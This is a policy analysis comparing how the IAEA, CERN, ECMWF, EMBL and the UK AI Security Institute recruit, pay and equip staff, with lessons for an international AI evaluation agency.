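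The IAEA is therefore competing for AI engineers at a grade that pays about $102,500 after tax in Vienna, unless the donor adds to the salary. But the work is quite different from evaluating frontier models. The advertisement treats experience of training or fine-tuning a model as an advantage rather than a requirement, and the models it names as examples include GPT-4 and BERT, which date from 2023 and 2018. An engineer who could do this job well might not know how to test whether a new model can plan a cyberattack. An AI agency would need people with rarer skills and could not assume that a similar advertisement would attract them.

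### Measuring uranium and testing models

The most important difference between the two jobs is what the inspectors measure. Uranium and plutonium have fixed physical properties, and the IAEA has a standard unit for them, the "significant quantity". One significant quantity is roughly enough material to make a nuclear bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. At the end of 2023, the IAEA had 235,939 significant quantities under safeguards.

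Inspectors can also use simple accounting to check whether any declared material has disappeared:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of material, receives 40 and ships 35. It should have 105 kilograms left. If inspectors measure 104.6, then 0.4 kilograms are unaccounted for. If the measurements have a combined standard error of 0.3 kilograms, measurement error could easily explain that gap, but a gap of 2 kilograms would need another explanation. Inspectors can judge the gap because they know what total to expect and how accurate their instruments are.

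An AI evaluator has no equivalent total. A developer can declare what its model can do, but neither the developer nor the evaluator has a complete list of abilities to check the declaration against. Evaluators also lack an agreed unit of dangerous capability and a good estimate of how much a model's score would change with better instructions.

Nuclear inspectors face a similar uncertainty when they look for material that a state has not declared, and the IAEA's way of reporting it is worth copying. In 2024 the IAEA concluded for 75 states that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61 states with the same agreements, it concluded only that *declared* material did, because it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared. An AI agency could likewise distinguish between "the model did not show this ability in our tests" and "we have good reason to think the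 model lacks this ability", since it will often have enough evidence only for the first statement.

The IAEA also recruits from an established profession. Its new inspectors have usually worked with nuclear technology for years, and the six-month course adds inspection skills to that experience. An AI agency could hire software engineers, security specialists and biologists with as much experience in their own fields, but it could hardly require five years of testing frontier models, because so few people have done that work for so long.

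The agency could adopt the IAEA's combination of a common course, practical exercises and a mentor, but it should not copy the timetable. If it advertised in April 2027 and followed the IAEA's schedule, its recruits would finish basic training in August 2028. By then, developers would have replaced many of the models that were current when the recruits applied. Smaller intakes several times a year, drawn from a roster of approved candidates, would shorten the wait. Instructors would also have to revise the practical exercises for each intake, so some instructors would need to be evaluators who still test new models.

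## CERN: a permanent staff that serves visiting researchers

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, relies on visiting researchers, whom it does not employ, for most of its research. It has 25 member states and runs the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring that collides protons at higher energies than any other machine. An AI agency built on this model would employ engineers to run its test facilities, and universities and national institutes would send researchers to use them.

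### Who works at CERN and who pays them

The figures below are for the end of 2025 and come from CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026).

| Group | Number | Mainly paid by |
|---|---|---|
| Staff (full-time equivalents) | 2,575 | CERN |
| Fellows and graduates, on short early-career contracts | 1,235 | CERN |
| Doctoral, technical and administrative students | 441 | CERN |
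| Users | 12,639 | Their own universities and institutes |

CERN has nearly five users, who are visiting scientists and engineers, for each member of staff. CERN pays them no salary, just as the IAEA pays none to its cost-free experts, but CERN's users are far more numerous. The ratio overstates their share of the work there, because they are not all on site at once. Even so, hiring a quarter of them would more than double CERN's staff.

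CERN's staff build and run the accelerators. In 2025 the accelerator programme took up 796 full-time posts, and upgrading the LHC took up another 172. International collaborations of universities and laboratories design and build most of the detectors that record the collisions, and they analyse the data. CERN contributes a fairly small team to each collaboration.

| LHC experiment | CERN staff (full-time equivalents) | Doctoral students |
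|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 50.5 | 1,200 |
| CMS | 44.6 | 1,225 |
| LHCb | 38.7 | 461 |
| ALICE | 45.9 | 397 |

Another 108 staff worked on detector upgrades. Even with them included, these experiments have more than eleven doctoral students for every CERN employee, not counting the professors and engineers who work alongside the students.

SHiP, an experiment due to start recording data in 2032, shows how CERN and its users divide the costs. Its collaboration includes 42 institutes from 18 countries. In 2025 CERN spent CHF 0.5 million on SHiP itself and CHF 4.9 million on preparing the experimental area that will house it.

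An AI agency could divide its work in a similar way. Its own staff would maintain secure computers and keep tests comparable from one model to the next, while outside biologists or security researchers designed the tests. It could also copy CERN's practice of checking important results twice. The ATLAS and CMS teams use different detectors to study the same kind of collisions, so each can check the other's findings.

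Universities might be less willing to pay for researchers to work at the agency than at CERN. A university pays a physicist to work at CERN partly because the physicist will publish the results. But an evaluator who finds a new way to misuse a model may have to keep it secret, and the developer may also insist on confidentiality. The agency would probably have to pay many of its visitors itself, and it would need to vet them all.

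### Five years, then a competition

New CERN staff usually start on a five-year contract. They can later apply for an indefinite position, according to a CERN (2026) advertisement for an IT department post. CERN's *Talent Acquisition Specialist* advertisement says a contract can run for up to eight years. At the end of 2025, 35% of staff were on limited-duration contracts.

This policy lets CERN keep some experts for a whole career, which the IAEA's seven-year rule is supposed to prevent. But those who do not win an indefinite post have to leave, and they are unlikely to return because CERN's *Recruitment Policy* rules out rehiring former staff except in unusual cases.

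Few CERN staff resign. CERN's *2021 5YR Staff salary review FAQ*, published by its human resources department, counts 70 resignations in a report covering 2016 to 2019, or less than 1% of staff a year. Of the 70 people who resigned, 62 were on limited-duration contracts, which only about a third of the staff had. Some of that difference must come from age, since younger people change jobs more often, but job insecurity probably plays a part. Slightly under half of all graduates took part in the CERN Staff Association's *CERN Five-Yearly Review Survey* (2026), and 82% of those who did thought the contract policy made CERN less attractive.

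### A pay review that looks at companies

CERN sets its own salaries, outside the UN common system, on a scale of ten grades. Every five years it compares them with pay at the private high-tech companies it mostly recruits from, whereas the UN uses a national civil service as its benchmark.

In the 2021 review, a pay service attached to the OECD chose Switzerland and Germany as the member states whose high-tech companies paid best. For each of 17 representative jobs in grades 4 to 10, which cover most technical, professional and managerial work, it found the 75th percentile of company salaries for comparable work. This figure included bonuses but not tax, and the service adjusted German pay for Geneva's cost of living. It compared each figure with the midpoint of CERN's range. The director-general uses such findings to draft a proposal, but the Council, where the member states sit, decides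 and can take the budget into account.

The 2021 review found that CERN's pay was competitive for technicians and engineers, but that Swiss companies consistently paid computing specialists more. The gap reached 29% at director level.

The measured gap between CERN's salaries and the higher ones in Swiss high-tech industry has narrowed, although CERN did not raise its salary scale after either of the last two reviews. Evrard (2025), in *Does the five-yearly review at CERN guarantee the laboratory's attractiveness?*, a seminar given for the Staff Association, puts the average gap at 41% in 2010, 31% in 2015 and 9% in 2021. CERN's human resources department attributes the smaller gap to changes in method, saying that CERN had redefined its jobs to include more senior people, which raised the salary midpoints, and that the pay service had calculated Swiss taxes for Geneva rather than Zürich.

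This type of review would suit an AI agency better than the UN's because it would register a rise in private pay, but it would still miss most of what AI developers offer. CERN considers only companies in its member states, which excludes those in the United States, an observer. The comparison covers salaries and bonuses, so it would miss much of the value of a package paid mainly in shares. It also draws on about 730 companies, so a few developers with very high salaries would hardly change the result. The agency's founders would have to name the developers as the comparison group and say how to value equity. Even then, the states could decline to pay more, as CERN's member states have.

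CERN is preparing its next review, for 2027. It will cover contracts and careers as well as salaries, according to the *Report by the Chair of TREF, Sarah Verth, to the Finance Committee* (Verth, 2026). TREF is the forum in which member states, management and staff discuss employment conditions.

### Hiring engineers and computing specialists

CERN has plenty of applicants. In 2025 it published 213 staff vacancies and received applications from 21,255 people. It interviewed 720 and hired 218. Over 18,000 people applied to its Graduate Programme, and 482 joined. The programme pays about 10% less than the fellowships it replaced, according to Evrard, but in June 2026 Verth reported record numbers of applicants. People at the start of their careers seem willing to accept lower pay for the experience and CERN's reputation.

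Experienced engineers are harder to attract. CERN's recruitment policy calls for a particular effort to recruit more technicians and technical engineers. In scientific computing, which supports the experiments' data work, CERN had 54.7 of its 59.6 planned full-time posts filled in 2025. Recruitment may not be the only cause of the shortfall, and CERN's general computing services had five more staff than planned. The scientific computing staff cost an average of CHF 246,000 each.

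CERN's human resources department thinks contracts and family life are bigger obstacles to recruitment than pay. New staff are 34 on average, and many would have to give up a permanent job and move a partner and children for a five-year contract. Some also have to learn another language. The Staff Association disagrees and thinks better pay and benefits are the best incentive.

The German figures support the human resources department's position. The 2021 review found that CERN paid more than German high-tech companies for the technical jobs it compared, after adjusting for living costs, yet Germany provides about 20% of the budget and only 6% of the staff. The case for higher pay is stronger for computing specialists, whom an AI agency would need most, because CERN pays them less than nearby Swiss companies do.

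### Nationality and the end of cooperation with Russia

States also care how many of their own people CERN employs. In *Careers and attractiveness / retention of talent at CERN* (Evrard, 2025), the director-general warns that some governments may support CERN's next collider only if they get more staff posts. CERN has responded by ensuring that candidates from underrepresented countries reach the final stage and by limiting candidates from overrepresented countries to half of the interview places. In 2025, 38% of new staff came from underrepresented member states, up from 21% the year before.

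CERN normally hires staff only from its member and associate member states, and an associate member can reach a ceiling on the hiring of its nationals. For jobs starting in 2026, CERN could not consider Pakistani or Lithuanian applicants. An AI agency with the same rules could not hire American or Chinese engineers unless their governments joined.

Users face fewer nationality restrictions, but governments can still exclude them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Council suspended the observer status of Russia and of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory near Moscow (CERN, 2023). CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia ended on 30 November 2024, and hundreds of scientists at Russian institutes lost their access. Russians who worked for institutes in other countries could stay, because the decision concerned institutional ties rather than nationality.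 CERN also kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute.

The Council made this decision for political reasons unrelated to the quality of the scientists' work. The experiments had years to prepare, but an AI agency that depended on visitors from a few countries might lose important expertise partway through an evaluation.

### A computer that states pay for at home

CERN's accelerators are in one place, but most of the computing for the LHC happens elsewhere. The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid links about 170 computing centres in more than 40 countries, and CERN provides roughly a fifth of its capacity.

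The grid has four tiers. Tier 0 is CERN's own data centre, which stores the raw data on tape and does the first round of processing. It divides a second copy among more than a dozen Tier 1 centres, mostly large national facilities, which store it and reprocess the data as methods improve. About 150 smaller Tier 2 sites, many of them at universities, run simulations and analyses. Physicists can also use local Tier 3 machines, which are not formally committed to the grid.

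Each year, the experiments estimate how much processing and storage they will need, and independent reviewers check the estimates. National funding agencies then pledge capacity and pay for the machines, electricity and staff at their own centres, while CERN pays for Tier 0 from its budget. Most of the grid's funding therefore never passes through CERN, and each government can spend its share on its own institutions.

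The system works well for physics. In 2025 the experiments recorded 252 petabytes of raw data, and the grid ran about 1.5 million jobs a day. The experiments used all the pledged capacity, plus another 30% that centres had spare. Coordination need not cost much. In 2024 CERN paid a membership fee of €86,250 to EGI (2026), a wider federation of hundreds of computing centres that it helped found.

States could also pledge time on national supercomputers to an AI agency, and they might prefer this to a larger cash contribution. Collision data is easy to split across sites because computers can process each collision separately. A frontier model, however, needs many closely connected chips just to run, and every centre that ran it would need a copy of its weights. Developers would be very unlikely to send their weights to 170 sites. The agency could use pledged machines to analyse test results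 or study openly available models, but most of its tests of unreleased systems would require a few highly secure centres or the developers' own computers.

### Who owns the machine

CERN's greatest advantage in recruitment is the LHC. A physicist who wants to study collisions at the highest energies has to work with CERN's data, and no company can offer a rival collider. In a CERN survey, people from underrepresented countries described the organization as the best place to be in particle physics and mentioned its infrastructure among its attractions. They also mentioned pay, so the LHC is only part of CERN's appeal.

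Engineers are less tied to CERN than scientists are. Some respondents complained that CERN no longer offered engineers and technicians cutting-edge technology, and others worried that its jobs were too specialised to help them find work in industry later. These complaints suggest that even a unique machine appeals less to the people who maintain it than to the scientists who use its results, though they do not show how many people felt that way.

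In AI, companies own the scarce computers. A researcher who wants to train or study the strongest models has good reason to join a developer, which can offer both those computers and a higher salary. An AI agency would be asking the researcher to accept less money and, quite possibly, worse equipment.

Advocates of a "CERN for AI" would solve this problem by giving a public institution its own machine. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed in 2025 that European countries and their partners build such a laboratory to develop trustworthy AI. It estimated the cost at €30 to 35 billion over the first three years, mostly for computing power. That is €10 to 12 billion a year, about seven times CERN's 2025 income of CHF 1.44 billion. The European Commission has also compared a less ambitious plan to CERN, a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", large computing centres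 that companies and scientists would share.

A public laboratory on this scale would make recruitment easier because its researchers could train large models, examine their internal workings and publish what they learned, which many developers would not allow. It could also train people who later became evaluators. Evidence from CERN gives some support to this argument, at least for researchers who care more about their subject than their salary.

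The machine would not stay unique for long, however. The LHC started running in 2008 and is still the most powerful collider in the world, but developers replace their AI chips every few years. States would have to keep paying for new chips, and the agency would appeal less to researchers if its hardware fell behind.

More importantly, the machine would not give evaluators the models they are supposed to test. Nature is the same for anyone with a good enough collider, but an AI evaluator has to study a particular company's model. Even an agency with the world's largest computer would need that company's permission or a legal right of access. If the agency trained frontier models, it would also compete with the developers it inspected, and they could reasonably object to showing it their weights. States that wanted both a laboratory and an inspectorate would do better to set them up separately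 and let staff move between them.

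## ECMWF and EMBL: intergovernmental bodies that run large scientific computing

Unlike CERN, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has private competitors. It produces global forecasts for national weather services. In 2022 and 2023, Nvidia, Huawei and Google DeepMind presented AI models that could rival its forecasts at a tiny fraction of the running cost. By February 2025, ECMWF was using its own AI system daily, so its experience is a fair test of whether an intergovernmental body can catch up with AI companies. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) instead worked with a company on protein structures, supplying data and hosting while the company supplied the model.

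### What ECMWF costs and what it pays

ECMWF has 23 member states, including Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye, and another 12 co-operating states, according to ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It had 578 staff in 2025, fewer than a quarter of CERN's. Of these, 305 worked at its headquarters in Reading, 222 in Bonn and 51 in Bologna, where it keeps its supercomputer.

ECMWF's *Financial Statements of Account 2024* show that its states provide only a third of its revenue.

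| Revenue in 2024 | £ million |
|---|---|
| Contributions from states | 62.7 |
| Externally funded work, largely for the EU | 82.3 |
| Sales of forecasts and data | 12.6 |
| Internal tax on salaries (also counted as a cost) | 16.6 |
| Other | 15.0 |
| Total | 189.2 |

Most of the external money pays for specific EU services, such as monitoring the climate and air quality. An AI agency could also take on paid work for governments, but the work would come with conditions, and the agency's members would still need to fund the staff and computers required to do it.

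ECMWF is outside the UN common system. It is one of the Co-ordinated Organisations, which also include the OECD and NATO and adjust salaries by a common method. The method follows civil service pay in a set of European countries, so, like the UN's method, it would not reflect a rise in developers' pay. ECMWF's staff probably earn more than they would on the UN scale, as OECD officials do.

ECMWF's own pension scheme has been expensive. At the end of 2024, it owed £347.6 million in future pensions and medical care for retired staff, more than five times what its member states contribute in a year. It had £110.5 million invested toward this, and the member states guarantee the whole amount. ECMWF paid pensions out of current income for decades and started setting aside the full cost of each year's new pension rights only in 2011. An AI agency with its own pay scale would do well to set aside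 that full cost from its first year.

### Replacing the supercomputer

ECMWF spent £23.6 million on computing in 2024, equal to 38% of its states' contributions. It gets its supercomputers through service contracts that last a few years, and must persuade its members to pay for each new one.

The French company Atos supplied ECMWF's present computer under a four-year contract that ECMWF valued at more than €80 million, or about €20 million a year. Bidders competed on price, technical quality, environmental impact, support and the performance they would commit to. ECMWF measured performance with trial versions of its own forecasting work, including reading and writing very large files. On those tests, the new machine was expected to deliver about five times the performance of the old one.

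The table compares ECMWF's last computer replacement with the one now under way. Dates for the last replacement come from *HPC2020* (Hawkins and Weger, 2020) and ECMWF's announcements. Dates for the current one come from *Virtual Computer Hall tour* (Langlois, 2026), a set of training slides, and from the tender notice reproduced in Stotles' *Procurement of a High Performance Computing Facility*.

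| Stage | Present computer | Next computer |
|---|---|---|
| Business case or budget | 2017 | 2025 |
| Invitation to tender | November 2018 | December 2025 |
| Deadline for bids | March 2019 | February 2026 |
| Choice of supplier | December 2019 | End of 2026 (planned) |
| Installation | 2020 (planned) | 2027 (planned) |
| Length of service | Four years | Five years |

ECMWF expected its present computer to be fully operational in 2021 but did not move its forecasts to it until October 2022, almost four years after inviting bids. The contract now runs until the end of October 2027, when the design of the computer's main processors will be eight years old. ECMWF can extend the contract by a month or a quarter at a time, which protects it if the next computer is late too.

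Part of the delay came from having to build a new data centre. In 2017 ECMWF concluded that its site in Reading could not hold the next generation of machines, according to Data Center Dynamics' *ECMWF opens new data center to house Atos supercomputer in Italy*. Its members accepted an offer from the Italian government and the region of Emilia-Romagna to house the computer in a former tobacco factory in Bologna. ECMWF occupies the premises free of charge for an initial 25 years, though it pays for most repairs inside. Britain and Germany also provide its offices rent-free. Governments compete to host such organisations, so an AI agency could hope for a free building. But it would need a reliable electricity supply from the host and a treaty guarantee that local authorities could not enter the building or seize its equipment.

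The computer has four clusters, split evenly between two halls, with just over a million processor cores in total. Together they can perform 30 million billion calculations a second. In November 2025 they ranked 227th to 230th on the TOP500 list of the world's most powerful supercomputers, which counts them separately. Almost all of this capacity is in ordinary processors, because ECMWF chose the machine to run physics equations. For AI work, the machine has only 240 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most developers use to train models, and ECMWF added half of those later. ECMWF's cloud service has another 32.

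ECMWF lets its member and co-operating states use a quarter of the computer's capacity for their own forecasts and research. It uses the other three quarters to run its own forecasts and, in between, its experiments. Each state has a computing representative who arranges access for its users. ECMWF (2026) says it keeps its own machine because forecasts have to run several times a day on a strict schedule, and because governments want the service under European control. An AI agency's work would be less regular, with a rush of tests before each major release, so secrecy would be a better reason than timing for it to own a computer.

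After fifty years, ECMWF still has to justify each new computer. Its director-general, Florian Pappenberger, argues in *Computing power is the backbone for sustaining world-leading weather forecasts* that maintaining a capability works far better than trying to rebuild it later. He was asking for money, but his point would apply even more to an AI agency, because its chips would go out of date sooner.

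### The company models

A traditional weather forecast starts with an "analysis", an estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment. A computer divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how the air, heat and moisture in each will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the time being forecast. Smaller boxes usually give a better forecast but take much more computing.

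A machine-learning model skips most of those calculations. Developers train it on decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours later. Forecasters can then feed each prediction back into the model to forecast further ahead. Training takes days or weeks, but the trained model produces a ten-day forecast in about a minute on a single chip.

Huawei and Google DeepMind trained their weather models on ERA5, an ECMWF dataset that anyone can download. ERA5 is a "reanalysis", meaning that ECMWF ran decades of old observations through one version of its forecasting system to get a consistent record of the world's weather. Bi and colleagues at Huawei (2023), in *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*, used 39 years of it to train Pangu-Weather. Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather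 forecasting*, used the same years to train GraphCast. They found GraphCast more accurate than ECMWF's best single forecast on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead. In 2024 Google DeepMind followed it with GenCast, which produces a range of possible forecasts and was more accurate than ECMWF's equivalent on 97% of 1,320 measures.

Huawei and Google DeepMind released their trained weather models, so ECMWF could test them itself instead of relying on the companies' results. It began running them every day on its own computers, starting from its own analyses, and publishing the forecasts. In *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2024), Ben Bouallègue and colleagues at ECMWF compared Huawei's Pangu-Weather with the physics model under the same conditions and found it about as accurate, including for extreme events. They also found that its forecasts were too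 smooth, drifted away from reality over time and predicted the strength of tropical cyclones poorly. An AI agency would want to test frontier models in the same way, but their developers seldom hand over the weights.

### How ECMWF built its own

In November 2020, before any of these models existed, The Next Platform quoted an ECMWF lead as saying that "GPUs and machine learning are essential to our survival". In 2023 ECMWF's Council approved £8.365 million for a four-year machine-learning project. The money came from the previous year's surplus, so ECMWF did not have to ask for higher contributions. The project cost about £2.1 million a year, roughly 1% of ECMWF's revenue.

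A trial version of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) was running before the end of that year. *AIFS* (2024), the paper that describes the system, has 16 authors, including the director-general at the time. The design borrows from GraphCast and other published work. One part of the model compresses the state of the atmosphere onto a coarser grid, a second moves it forward by six hours, and a third converts the result back to the original grid. A ten-day forecast takes forty of these six-hour steps.

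For the first operational version, ECMWF trained the model on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022 and then adjusted it using its own daily analyses from 2016 to 2022. Later changes made the model less likely to produce impossible results and substantially improved its rainfall forecasts, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025).

All of this took very little computing by the standards of AI companies. The next table shows the number of chips each group reported multiplied by the time it took to train the final model.

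| Model | Chips and time | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | 192 Nvidia V100s, about 16 days for each of four networks | about 295,000 |
| GraphCast | 32 Google TPU v4s, about four weeks | about 21,500 |
| AIFS, 2024 version | 64 Nvidia A100s, about one week | about 10,800 |

The table gives only a rough idea of scale, because the chips differ in speed and the figures leave out failed experiments. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, ECMWF's final training run would have cost little more than $20,000, and it could have fit on half of the GPUs ECMWF had at the time. A developer running 50,000 chips for three months would use about 108 million chip-hours, ten thousand times as many as ECMWF's run.

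ECMWF develops Anemoi, the open-source software behind AIFS, with twelve national weather services, which have used it to build their own models, including Germany's AICON and Norway's Bris. For larger training runs, the partners have used four European public supercomputers, including LUMI in Finland and JUPITER in Germany (ECMWF, 2026). Meteorological Technology International's *ECMWF adds three new partners to Machine Learning Project* reports that ECMWF signed an agreement in June 2026 to add Latvia, Morocco and Slovenia to its machine-learning project.

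### How good is AIFS?

ECMWF began running AIFS operationally alongside its physics model on 25 February 2025, a little over two years after Huawei and Google DeepMind first described their models. In July, ECMWF added an ensemble version, which makes 51 forecasts at a time to show how uncertain the outlook is.

Both versions beat their physics-based counterparts on most measures and at almost every time range. ECMWF says they typically reduce error by 5 to 15% for forecasts several days ahead, with gains of up to 20% on some measures. AIFS also predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better. ECMWF's researchers have more recently extended it to the sea. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports about 10% less error in wave height than ECMWF's operational wave model, which makes a forecast about as accurate as one the operational model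 made a day later for the same event. ECMWF (2025) estimates that AIFS uses around a thousand times less energy to make a forecast.

Error scores can make this sort of model look better than it is, however. Suppose a storm of strength 10 will hit either town A or town B, with equal probability. A forecaster who picks one town will be exactly right half the time. The other half, the forecast will be wrong by 10 in both towns, a total squared error of 10² + 10² = 200, so the average is 100. A forecaster who predicts a storm of strength 5 in both towns always has a squared error of 5² + 5² = 50. The second forecaster's average error is half as large, but the weather they predict cannot happen. Models trained to minimise squared error learn to blur their forecasts in this way, which helps explain why Pangu-Weather's were so smooth. ECMWF trained the ensemble version of AIFS with a different score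 that rewards a realistic spread of outcomes.

AIFS also forecasts in less detail. Its grid points are 31 kilometres apart, compared with 9 kilometres in the physics-based ensemble, so each covers about twelve times the area. AIFS still needs the physics-based system to supply its starting point, the current state of the atmosphere. That system works this out using about 60 million of the 800 million observations ECMWF collects every day. ECMWF describes the two systems as complementary.

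These results come from ECMWF itself, but its forecasts are public and anyone can compare them with the weather. They show that AIFS is better than the physics model on most measures, but are weaker evidence on how it compares with the companies' newest models, which Google and Microsoft have continued to develop. Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, place AIFS among several systems that match or exceed physics-based forecasts, which is probably the safest claim. ECMWF caught up with methods that could have made its main product obsolete. It lacked the companies' salaries and computers, but it had the best data in the field, its competitors' published methods and a problem small enough to solve on a few dozen chips.

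### EMBL's nine-year limit

EMBL is a life sciences laboratory with nearly 30 member states and six sites, including its headquarters in Heidelberg. It recruits most of its group leaders early in their careers, often straight from a postdoctoral post, and gives them far more independence than universities usually do. Core funding from the member states pays for a small team and equipment, so a new group leader can start work without first winning a grant. Specialists run shared facilities for work such as microscopy and gene sequencing, so each group does not have to buy the instruments or learn to use them.

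In return, nearly everyone eventually has to leave. A group leader gets a five-year contract, which can be extended by four years after a review by outside scientists. Most other staff have the same nine-year limit, though a few senior scientists and people in long-term services can stay longer. The limit keeps posts open for young scientists and, like the IAEA's rotation, sends experienced people back to their home countries. This helps member states justify their contributions, especially those with few strong laboratories.

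EMBL's nine-year limit is two years longer than the IAEA's. If a group leader needs eighteen months to set up a laboratory and spends the last eighteen months looking for a new post and helping the team find theirs, six productive years remain, compared with four under a seven-year limit. EMBL still has to replace at least 11% of the affected staff each year, and more because many people leave early. The remaining staff must spend time recruiting and training replacements. The limit is also harder to justify for the engineers who run databases and instruments, since users want the same service year after year and gain little from a change of staff.

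EMBL can still attract good candidates because leaving usually helps their careers. Successful group leaders can expect offers of permanent chairs elsewhere. An AI agency could similarly offer young researchers their own team and budget at 32, a few years of access to many developers' models, and a reputation that would help them get their next job. Universities and national institutes would need to provide enough of those jobs, or most of the agency's alumni would go to the developers. The agency should also exempt the people who maintain its secure systems and its tests from any limit on how long staff can stay.

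### The AlphaFold database

Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. Finding a protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Over five decades, researchers had deposited about 180,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive. EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute, near Cambridge, helps to run both this archive and UniProt, a public database of protein sequences.

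Google DeepMind used public archives like these to train AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. In 2020 it won CASP, a regular contest in which entrants are given protein sequences and predict the structures. Laboratories have already worked out these structures but not yet released them, so neither the entrants nor their models have access to the answers. Jumper and colleagues (2021) published the method in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* and released the code.

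DeepMind then ran the model and supplied the predicted structures, while EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute hosted them, linked them to its other databases and helped biologists use them. The AlphaFold database opened in July 2021 with more than 350,000 structures, including nearly all human proteins, and a year later it had over 200 million. It is free, even for companies. Each prediction includes a confidence score from 0 to 100 for every part of the protein, so biologists can see which parts to trust and which to check in the laboratory.

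EMBL got far more from this than it could have produced alone, and DeepMind gained users and credibility among biologists. But in May 2024 DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, without releasing its code. Many scientists protested, and in November the company released the code for non-commercial use and let academics apply for the weights. EMBL could still host the older predictions, but it could not make DeepMind share the new model on the same terms.

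### What an AI agency could copy

Some of these arrangements would work well for an AI agency. States already know how to share the cost of a computer, and a host government may provide the building. National AI institutes could develop testing software together, as the weather services developed Anemoi, and each could adapt it to its own needs. Smaller countries would benefit most. Norway's weather service and ECMWF are helping Malawi's forecasters try the Bris model, which they could hardly have built themselves. An AI agency could give similar help with evaluations to countries without an institute, as the leaders' call for trusted testing in every region would require.

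ECMWF's buying timetable would suit the agency less well. If the agency invited bids in 2027 and took as long as ECMWF did last time, it would start work on its computer in 2031. Using an existing data centre would probably shorten the wait, as ECMWF hopes it will in 2027, but even two years is long compared with the life of a frontier model. The agency would do better to rent capacity at first and insist on the right to change chips during any longer contract.

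An AI agency would differ most from ECMWF and EMBL in what it could offer companies. ECMWF and EMBL had spent decades collecting data that the companies needed, and they gave it away to everyone. When the companies used it well, they published enough for ECMWF to learn from them. An AI agency would start with no such archive, and developers can train frontier models without its help. It could build up resources useful to developers, such as difficult tests that no model has seen or confidential reports of incidents across the industry, but this would take years.

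The agency would also have fewer chances to check its conclusions. Forecasters can compare a forecast with the next day's weather, and a laboratory can check a predicted protein structure. For narrow skills, such as finding a flaw in software, the agency could copy CASP and use problems whose answers it had kept secret. No such answer exists for a broader question, such as whether a model would help a terrorist group more than the internet already does.

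The agency would not need to match the developers at building models, though. ECMWF had to produce better forecasts or lose its purpose, whereas an evaluator only has to measure what others have built. Training a few small models would still teach its staff much about how models learn and fail, and AIFS suggests that a public body can afford to do that. The agency could not train a frontier model, because a single run may need thousands of times as much computing as AIFS did.

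## The UK AI Security Institute: building a technical team inside government

Unlike ECMWF and EMBL, the UK AI Security Institute tests AI models it doesn't own, and it employs the kind of people an international agency would want. Britain built it in about three years, inside a civil service whose ordinary pay and hiring rules are almost as poorly suited to AI researchers as the UN's.

### From taskforce to institute

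Rishi Sunak's government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and relaunched it as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November. The next government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It does research and testing but has no power to regulate. The institute's leaders say on its *About* page that they designed it "like a startup in the government".

By June 2026 the institute reported more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, slightly more than the £62.7 million that ECMWF's states together contributed in 2024. One country already funds a testing body of this size, so the cost for each would be modest if thirty countries shared it.

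The government gave the institute £240 million in 2025, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article. At £66 million a year, that would last about three and a half years. In October 2026 the chancellor announced another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If ministers spread the new money over three years, the annual budget would rise by £40 million, or about 60%. The institute has kept its funding under three prime ministers from two parties. An international agency would need many governments to keep funding it in the same way.

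### A salary in two parts

The institute pays its technical staff a civil service salary plus a "technical allowance", which is ordinary pay that they can spend as they like. The figures below come from its *Misuse Red Team* job advertisement, which closed on 30 September 2026. The last column applies the advertised pension rate of 28.97% of base salary.

| Level | Base salary (£) | Technical allowance (£) | Total salary (£) | Employer's pension contribution (£) |
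|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39,850 | 25,150–35,150 | 65,000–75,000 | 11,500 |
| 4 | 47,355 | 37,645–47,645 | 85,000–95,000 | 13,700 |
| 5 | 61,620 | 43,380–53,380 | 105,000–115,000 | 17,900 |
| 6 | 74,605 | 50,395–60,395 | 125,000–135,000 | 21,600 |
| 7 | 74,605 | 70,395 | 145,000 | 21,600 |

The allowance makes up between 39% and 50% of the total. Because the pension depends only on base salary, the government can raise someone's allowance without paying more towards their pension. At level 7, a contribution based on the whole salary would cost about £42,000 a year instead of £21,600. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so the institute can give a senior researcher £10,000 or £20,000 more by changing only the allowance.

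These salaries fall outside the civil service's pay framework for other digital specialists. The institute justifies this by the depth of AI expertise it needs, but it also pays some people who manage research on the same scale. It offers identical pay in its advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, and tells candidates they need not be machine-learning researchers. Sharing the scale may reduce resentment within research teams, but it does not help staff outside the scheme. A colleague who received only the level 5 base salary would earn little more than half as much as an engineer at that level.

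Most of the institute's offers are worth less than a mid-career UN post. After British income tax and national insurance, £145,000 leaves about £88,600, or $118,000 at an assumed rate of $1.33 to the pound. A new P-4, a mid-career UN grade, takes home about $132,500 in Vienna and $151,000 in New York. The institute has nevertheless hired more than 100 technical people. An agency on the UN pay scale could not outbid AI developers, but Britain's experience suggests that a public body can assemble a capable team without doing so.

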